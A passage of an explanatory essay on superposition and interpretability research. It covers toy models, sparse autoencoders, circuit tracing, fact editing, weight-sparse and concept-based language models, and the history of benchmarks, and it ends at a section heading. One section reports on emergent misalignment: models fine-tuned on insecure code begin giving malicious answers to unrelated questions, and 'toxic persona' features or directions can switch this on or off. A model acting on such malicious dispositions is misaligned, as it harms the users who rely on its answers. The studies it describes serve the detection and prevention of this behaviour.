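It is harder to say how common these neurons are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that were most active for each of two classes of film review, and the two sets had more than 60% of their neurons in common. Two random sets of that size would share about 30%, but the two kinds of review also share most of their vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron that seems to respond to two concepts may be responding to one word with two senses, such as "bank".

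Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, although many researchers and grantmakers conflate the two, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The relabelled cheque reader, which passed on the sum and difference of the dollars and cents, shows polysemanticity without superposition. Each number responds to both quantities, but the directions for dollars and cents are still at right angles, so rotating the signal back separates them exactly. With superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own unit, because there are more features than units.

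### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough for a person to draw. The input x is a list of features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

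Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of those directions, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss adds up the squared errors, weighted by the importance I of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

How the network stored five features in two hidden dimensions depended on how rare the features were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

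In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, and that b is zero. Before the ReLU, the readings are

- **Feature 1:** 1
- **Features 2 and 5 (its neighbours):** 0.31
- **Features 3 and 4:** −0.81

The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the correct one. A slightly negative offset can also remove the two false readings of 0.31, but it lowers the correct reading too. Longer direction vectors can bring the reading for a feature with a value of 1 back to exactly 1, but weaker values still read too low.

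The code fails badly when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, each reads as only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, reads as 0.62. This matters less as features become rarer. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in 1%, that falls to about 0.1%. Making features ten times rarer makes them about eighty times less likely to occur together, but reduces the benefit of storing each one only tenfold.

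The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case. Two features, each present with probability p, share a single number. One raises it by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The sign shows which feature is present, but if both are present, they cancel and the network misses both. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below a half. When p is 1%, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

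This matches the 1986 sparsity condition, since coarse coding also worked only when few features were present at once. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the close connection to distributed representations. Their experiments also showed that ordinary training produces such codes without anyone designing them, but only if the network has a nonlinearity. Without the ReLU, interference always cancelled or outweighed the benefit of storing extra features, and the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. Superposition is therefore a known cause of polysemantic neurons in these toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their findings would apply to real ones.

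Overlap may also make a system's behaviour harder to predict, because many small changes to an input can add up along overlapping directions. In the toy model, vulnerability to deliberate small changes more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues also report that when Stevinson and colleagues (2026) widened a synthetic classifier until every class could have its own direction, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues consider the link demonstrated in controlled examples like these but unresolved for deep networks in general.

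### Choice or consequence

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that training divides among features. The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 0.4, so the five together use the full capacity of the two dimensions. The best allocation adds capacity to a feature until the next small amount would reduce the loss more if it went to another feature.

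Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network that squares its activations. The answer depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is high when most of their variation comes from rare, large values. If k is 3 or less, each feature gets either a full dimension or none. If k is higher, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a cut-off that depends on the budget. For example, a feature that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be a fixed positive value or its negative has a kurtosis of 100, so such features would share dimensions if their importance were between 2% and 100% of the cut-off.

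On this account, superposition results largely from training a network of limited width on data with many rare features. Designers could avoid it by making the network wider or by giving up the less important features. They can also influence it somewhat through the choice of architecture. Scherlis and colleagues found that some architectures produced more polysemantic neurons than others.

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues used theory and experiments to show that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Training starts from random weights, so two features may start on the same neuron. If each of 100 features starts on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs will share. Regularisation (a penalty that discourages, for example, unnecessary activity) or noise can then strengthen the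 overlap instead of removing it. Lecomte and colleagues called for research into how far polysemantic neurons can be avoided and how much avoiding them would reduce performance.

Some experiments suggest that neurons can be shared among fewer features with little harm to performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) started neurons with a negative offset, so that fewer were active at first. More neurons ended up with a single meaning, and the loss did not increase, even when there were fewer neurons than features. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones without adding nonzero weights. The networks became less polysemantic and more accurate on logic tasks.

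The evidence from large models is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the early layers of some language models that each responded to many unrelated word sequences. Three of these neurons added together identified one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition predicts this pattern, although the researchers did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from limited width and how much from accident or rotation. Superposition is therefore only a suspected main cause of polysemanticity in large models.

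Designers in 2012 could not have built networks wide enough to give every rare feature its own unit. They could easily have changed the starting offsets, but researchers didn't work out why this might help until a decade later.

### Unmixing features after training

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate features from a finished model. It takes the activations h from one layer, turns them into a much longer list z, and rebuilds h from that list:

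z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in the activations. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which favours describing each input with few directions. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

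Suppose the pentagon network stores feature 2 at the point (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder could represent this point as 0.31 of the first axis plus 0.95 of the second, for a total activity of 1.26, or with one direction that points straight at it, for a total of 1. The penalty is lower for the single direction, which is the true feature. Researchers then describe each entry of z by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. They often call these entries latents because they are not sure whether the entries match the features the model uses.

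In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method to a large model, training autoencoders with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to security flaws in code or to deception, and artificially activating them changed the model's output accordingly. These were selected successes, and Templeton and colleagues expected that they had found only a tiny fraction of the model's features.

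Bigger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but perhaps not steadily less. Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variation is

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

The curve puts the unexplained share at about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. If the curve held for all larger dictionaries, the share would never fall below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and nobody has derived it from the theory of superposition.

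Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained autoencoders on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variation but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A third design recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same test. With a real model, however, researchers have no list of true features to check the designs against.

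The readable descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem. In another test, Korznikov and colleagues left part of each autoencoder at its random starting values. A language model given the descriptions could still predict when latents would be active, scoring 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. People can also see patterns too readily. When Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, the annotators found a pattern 80% of the time. They found a pattern 82% of the time for random directions, but only 14% of the time for random sets of sentences. Partly random autoencoders did markedly worse than trained ones on a more demanding test, a task where researchers know which internal changes should alter the answer.

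Some of the mistakes come from the sparsity penalty itself. One latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B activated on words beginning with S, but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also encoded its first letter. Activating both latents would use two units of activity, while combining them in one uses only one unit and gives an equally good reconstruction. This can happen even when the true features are at right angles, so superposition isn't needed to explain it. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves a related result, that autoencoders can themselves split or mix features that often occur together because they have to reconstruct accurately while keeping activity low.

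The share of variation explained may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the activations for a concept into a small part, linked to the words the model was disposed to produce, and a remainder. The small part held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's small part brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct most of the variation in a layer and still miss what matters most for behaviour. The models in this study were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

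### Usefulness against simpler methods

Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making Gemma models write about a given concept. They gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, following instructions and including the concept, and combined them.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| A very small fine-tuned change to the model's activations | 0.543 |
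| Adding the average difference between examples with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Turning up an autoencoder latent | 0.165 |

Autoencoders also did worse than simpler methods at detecting 500 named concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary logistic regression did better on average when labelled data were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. Part of the problem may be that the right latent is hard to pick. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents with labelled examples, autoencoder steering came close to a fine-tuning method, although prompting still worked better.

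These comparisons start with a concept that somebody has already named, which favours methods trained on labelled examples. An autoencoder is more useful when people don't know what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to tell two professions apart, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person read the 67 latents that the classifier relied on and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left accuracy unchanged. On a larger model, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 18.2% to 50.0%, and in both cases the person had to know that gender was irrelevant.

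### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which features alone don't explain. Researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. For one prompt, they then graph which latents activate which others on the way to the answer. "Error nodes" add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the graph still produces the model's real output.

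Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how much of the influence in these graphs ran only through readable latents. For an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, the share was 61% when each transcoder could write to all later layers, and the other 39% passed through error nodes. The share was 37% when each transcoder covered only one layer. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model drew information from one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

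If a graph describes the real mechanism, it should help people predict the effect of a change. Anthropic tested this in a May 2026 update, using ten groups of latents that looked alike. A language model predicted which latent in each group would steer a given prompt, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent, 0.381 when it also saw the later latents that each one affected, and 0.355 with all the available information. Circuit information improved the predictions, but most of the uncertainty remained.

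Superposition may be part of the reason. Olah and colleagues (2025) argued from toy models that a weight linking two features can combine a real step in the model's reasoning with an accidental overlap between the features' directions. They suspected this makes it hard to combine graphs for single prompts into one map of the whole model, but they presented the idea as preliminary and had low confidence in it.

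### Editing one fact

Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that shared connections can cause interference, but researchers hoped that a large language model might still keep each fact in an area small enough to edit. In 2022, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the model's internal activations one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The middle layers mattered most, and the researchers' editing method, ROME, rewrites weights there.

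Hase and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that where tracing located a fact barely predicted where an edit would work best, and edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not picked out. This may be because information about a fact passes through many layers, and changing any of them can change the answer. That explanation is simpler than superposition, which isn't known to account for the result. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with neurons that detect French text. Disabling one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a neuron can reliably detect something without having much effect on the output.

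Superposition gives a better account of why edits damage other facts. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, analysed ROME and related methods, which treat a layer as a table of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of activity that a subject produces, and multiplying it by the layer's weights gives the value, which holds the fact. An edit changes the weights so that one key gives a new value. After a series of edits, the unwanted change to another fact j is

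Σᵢ p(i, j) × δᵢ, where p(i, j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ.

Here δᵢ is the change that edit i was meant to make, and C describes how the keys vary together. The factor p is zero if two keys are at right angles after rescaling to even out this variation.

If five facts had keys arranged like the pentagon, editing one would change its two neighbours by 31% of the intended amount and the other two by 81% in the opposite direction. The ReLU removed the negative overlaps when the toy network read its features, but it can't remove them here because the weights being edited come after the layer's nonlinearity.

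Overlaps in real models are usually much smaller. Hu and colleagues measured them in six families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, and found some overlap in every layer they examined. Most values were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Facts overlapped less in larger models. The errors still accumulate, and ROME can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits.

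Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason for this failure. Their formula shows that overlapping keys cause side effects in this family of methods, but not that overlap accounts for all the damage or that other ways of editing must fail too. They expect the errors to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but positive and negative overlaps could partly cancel, which would slow that growth.

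Changing a model's activations while it runs leaves the weights unchanged, but it also has side effects. Wu and colleagues found that every steering method they tested made Gemma follow instructions less well as the steering got stronger. Cassano and colleagues (2026) examined published methods that use autoencoders to remove a concept from image generators. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting images had visible defects, compared with 1–2% for the original generators. They attributed the damage to activations outside the range that occurred in training, which can happen with or without superposition. For one method, using the latents only to find the affected parts of an image, and then replacing those parts, cut the defect rate from 57% to 16%.

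### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behavior far beyond what those examples cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it in other conditions, including in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

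Wang and colleagues searched for a concept nobody had named in advance by using sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, could predict whether a model would misbehave. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore alignment.

Other researchers have found similarly small causes of emergent misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports a single direction that misaligns a normal chat model when added and realigns a misaligned one when removed. A direction taken from one fine-tuned model also worked on models trained with different data. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by keeping training from strengthening a fixed set of features.

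Minegishi and colleagues (2026) proposed that superposition is responsible, because fine-tuning that strengthens the features needed for insecure code also strengthens any features whose directions overlap with them, and some of these may be harmful. In several models, training data that caused misalignment activated features closer to the harmful ones. Removing the half of a training set closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, but having a language model pick out the bad examples worked about as well as the feature-based method.

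*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a different explanation, that the model already has a general representation of a malicious character and fine-tuning makes it more active. Blocking a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the activity in the first set of directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned also made it misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

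The two explanations correspond to the two effects of shared units that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986. If unrelated features overlap because the network has too little room to keep them separate, bad behaviour spreads through interference, and a wider network should have less of it. If insecure code and malicious advice both draw on one idea of a bad character, bad behaviour spreads through generalisation, as when a fact about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas, and extra width wouldn't prevent it. Superposition is so far only a suspected cause of emergent misalignment, and the blocking experiments fit the second explanation at least as well.

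## Language models built to be readable, and what that costs

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing to try to work out what a model has learned after it is trained. A few have instead trained language models to be easier to read from the start. Their experiments are the closest thing to a test of what deep learning would have gained and lost if researchers had limited how freely concepts spread across many units.

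In an early attempt in 2022, Elhage and colleagues changed only the nonlinearity. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by a share. The shares add up to 1 and strongly favour the largest inputs. If three neurons receive 4, 1 and 1, they output about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. If four neurons each receive 1, each outputs only 0.25. A layer therefore weakens any signal that it spreads evenly over many neurons.

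According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), this change increased the share of neurons that responded to a single recognisable concept, without making the models worse at predicting text. But Elhage and colleagues also found some evidence that it had hidden other features more deeply. The models needed an extra rescaling step to keep their performance, and that step could amplify features spread over many small activations.

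### Removing nearly all the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead restricted the connections between neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the work as a bet that a network would be simpler if it had many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. A neuron with so few connections has less opportunity to take part in many concepts.

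The training procedure repeats three steps:

1. **Update:** The computer adjusts every weight by backpropagation, including those that are currently zero.
2. **Cut:** In each table of weights, it keeps the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. A weight that has been cut can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. **Tighten:** It lowers the number of weights to keep, usually until halfway through training. The sparsest models end with about one weight in 1,000 above or below zero.

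A table connecting 2,048 units to 2,048 others has about 4.2 million weights, so at that level about 4,200 would remain nonzero. The limit applies only to the number of nonzero weights, so engineers can widen the network without adding connections. Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text, while widening it with a fixed number of connections improved both interpretability and prediction.

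Most of the models had eight layers and a design much like GPT-2's. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by larger OpenAI models, then tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it had to track whether a variable held a string or a set.

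For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. Their pruning algorithm gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel that carries information between layers) an on-off switch. It learned which nodes to switch off by balancing accuracy on the task against the number of nodes left, and it held each switched-off node at its average activity. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

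At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights in use) that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test, disabling only the nodes in the circuit. Performance on the task collapsed, so the model needed those nodes.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. It relies on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Each token has a key and a value, which is the information it passes on. The token receiving information has a query, and attention goes to the tokens whose keys best match that query.

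Suppose the model has read a command to print, an opening double quotation mark and the word "hello". It closes the string in three steps:

1. **Detect:** In the first layer, one neuron becomes active for an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. **Find:** In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key. The query is always positive, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
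3. **Copy:** The head uses the second neuron's signal as the value and copies it to the last token. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This circuit is almost as clear as the 1986 symmetry network, but it isn't completely separate from the rest of the model. Its main components have 41 connections to other parts, though this task uses only nine of those connections, and some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

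### A failure predicted from the circuit

In another task, the model had to close a list with either one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list.

The circuit relies on an average rather than a count, so it should fail on long lists. For example, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among ten. When Gao and colleagues tried longer nested lists, the full, unpruned model did start closing them with one bracket instead of two. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Long lists also caused errors in dense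 models of similar ability, so studying the readable model had revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

This is direct evidence that interpretability can help with control, because the researchers predicted how a system would behave on inputs they had not yet tried. But the example is small, since Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly interpret the circuit that tracks a variable's type. The bracket circuit has few parts, but those parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would probably have been hard to find without knowing the task.

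### Whether the circuits describe the model

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not work the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained his own sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. The advantage was clear in two of his three tasks and weaker in the third, recognising questions.

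He then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. After a phrase about a person, the model had to write "when" if the person's name was female and "is" if it was male. Training on stories gives no reason to expect a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes. Pruning may therefore create some of the circuits it finds by removing everything else.

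Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the examples used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on reversal. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right answer almost no probability in those same-gender cases.

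Drori concluded that the pruning method was flawed, not that sparse training was a bad idea. He also thought in hindsight that setting the disabled nodes to their average activity, instead of to zero as he had done, might have given more faithful circuits. His results are therefore a reason for caution about Gao and colleagues' circuits but don't refute them. The evidence for the bracket circuit goes beyond its small size, because it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model.

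Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked when each weight matters instead of pruning. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules to describe those places, such as "the current token is a digit". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect. Restoring it everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. They then checked the rules on text that the language model had not seen.

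| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that worked on one new text | Rule worked reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training data. The dense one has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so each weight tends to matter less. But sparse models also did better in comparisons of weights with similar effects. In the code model, one neuron that responded to numbers had nine incoming weights, and different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

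Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The weights may be more readable than this suggests, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, so even a weight with a good rule isn't fully explained.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Much of the gap comes from the design of graphics processors, which get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered and don't form regular blocks, so the chip must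 either multiply mostly by zero or use the slower circuits.

A chip designed for sparse networks would reduce this disadvantage, but Gao and colleagues think it could not remove it. Such a chip would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. Training is also inefficient, because the computer has to calculate an update for every possible connection to decide which ones to keep, and many neurons stop responding to anything. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement here, for example by finding better ways to revive those neurons.

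The researchers have also had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. The researchers consider sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

They therefore tried using a sparse model to help them understand a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model and added "bridges" that convert one model's activations into the other's at each stage. During training, a calculation could start in one model and finish in the other, and the loss penalised any difference from the dense model's usual output. Researchers could then change one readable channel in the sparse model and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense one.

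In a four-layer dense model, changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that indicated whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, but suggest that training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception, might be computationally feasible even for a frontier model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues caution that training sparse models to find circuits adds substantial computation and may make the result less faithful to the original model.

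### Naming the concepts in advance

A concept bottleneck makes a network express its intermediate result as named concepts. A program that rates restaurant reviews might first score the food and the service, then add up those scores with fixed weights. A reader can see which concept lowered the rating. But if noise isn't one of the concepts, a complaint about noise can't affect the rating. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

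The largest language model of this kind comes from a company called Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The company built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. Just before the model chooses its output, it writes its internal signal as a sum:

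h = k + u + ε

Here k combines the labelled concepts that are active, u combines concepts that the model has learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible token y splits exactly into three parts:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the list of output weights for that token. A person can therefore rank the concepts by how much each contributed to it, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining. Training often replaces the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels, to discourage the model from using the concept values to carry other information.

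The developer's own results put the penalty for adding a concept layer far below that of sparse weights. The layer accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of training computation, Madsen and colleagues found that adding it had a small effect that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but those models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect.

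This design sacrifices less but also explains less. About 88% of the output scores came from concepts, but that figure includes unlabelled ones. The concept layer also comes after the whole transformer, so it shows which concepts contributed to a word but not how the transformer arrived at them. The readable displays of hybrid self-driving cars can have the same limitation. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many concept-based language models have only one concept stage near the output and proposes placing concepts at several layers.

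Giving each concept its own direction doesn't prevent side effects either. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept of academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because their output weights pointed in the opposite direction to the concept. They fixed this with a ReLU that blocked the unwanted increases, much as the ReLU in the pentagon network removed negative overlaps.

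### A return to local codes

*Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025) also revives local representations, proposing them for language models. It describes a "locality dial", a penalty that confines a model's attention to chosen blocks of text. The paper contains mathematics but no experiments.

In *AILA*, Diederich (2025) tested the dial on a two-layer model with 23 million parameters, trained on about two million tokens from Wikipedia. At the highest setting, the model concentrated its attention on about 3.5 times fewer positions, but its perplexity rose from 4.66 to 8.51. A lower setting matched the ordinary model's perplexity but reduced the spread of attention only from 7.18 to 7.14 bits. These perplexities are implausibly low for such a small model, which suggests a problem with the test.

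The blocks in this experiment were groups of five neighbouring words, not concepts, so the experiment doesn't test the local codes that Feldman and Page defended.

### What an earlier start might have changed

Researchers had the basic idea of a sparse network by 1990, when LeCun and colleagues published a method for removing unimportant weights. They wanted smaller, more efficient networks rather than readable ones. Researchers could have trained sparse networks for readability decades ago, when networks were small enough for people to inspect every connection.

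Keeping that approach as networks grew would have required much more computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, making up a factor of 100 to 1,000 takes about three to five years. If the factor stayed the same in larger models, which nobody has shown, a field that used only sparse networks might have reached each level of ability a few years later. But any developer could have avoided that delay by dropping the restriction.

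More years of work on sparse training would probably have made it more efficient, and chip makers might have designed different processors if their customers had wanted sparse networks. Gao and colleagues based their estimate on one project that used hardware suited to dense networks, though their argument about wiring suggests that some of the disadvantage would have remained.

The concept-based approach seems to have smaller drawbacks, but it would have been much harder to use in 2012 because Guide Labs needed an automatic system to label a trillion tokens. The other recent projects also relied on opaque language models, which wrote the training code for the sparse models and the rules for individual weights. Researchers in 2012 would have had to do such work by hand or settle for far fewer concepts.

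It is also unclear how readable a more capable model would be. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even a successful version of their method would produce very large circuits for complex behaviour, and that some abilities may have no simple description. Matching quotation marks has an obvious correct method that a person can look for in the model, but deceiving a user or planning a long project may not.

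A more direct test of the link to control would be to fine-tune a sparse model and an equally capable dense one on the same insecure code, then compare how far the bad behaviour spreads. If it spread less in the sparse model, shared units would be a more likely cause of emergent misalignment. Both models would have to be capable enough to show the effect, and the sparse models trained so far may be too small.

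## How accuracy benchmarks decided which methods survived

Sparse and concept-based language models give up some predictive accuracy to be easier for people to understand. A paper proposing that tradeoff in 2012 would probably have been hard to publish, because reviewers at the main machine learning conferences had come to expect a new method to beat existing ones on a benchmark, and the benchmark usually measured only accuracy.

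### The common task framework

This way of working began at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Liberman, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, describes DARPA's "common task" as an open competition with shared training data and a formal numerical score. The arrangement, now known as the common task framework, usually works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a task and give every team the same training data.
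2. They hold back a test set, which the teams may not use to build or tune their systems.
3. A fixed rule turns each system's answers on the test set into one score, such as the percentage of words it got right.
4. The teams explain their methods to one another, so everyone can copy what the winner did.

DARPA had previously given a few elite groups large grants with few conditions, and it found the results hard to judge. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) cites an official history in which managers of a 1980s programme assessed projects partly by the speakers' body language and nervousness. In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed that research groups compete by testing their systems on recordings that were new to those systems. The group with the most accurate system would win the grant.

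Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne, who ran the first contest, with restarting American funding after AI's collapse, and say that no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time. According to a session summary from the American science society AAAS (2011), common tasks began as a way to guard against fraud but proved very good at spreading methods and letting newcomers into the field.

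### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

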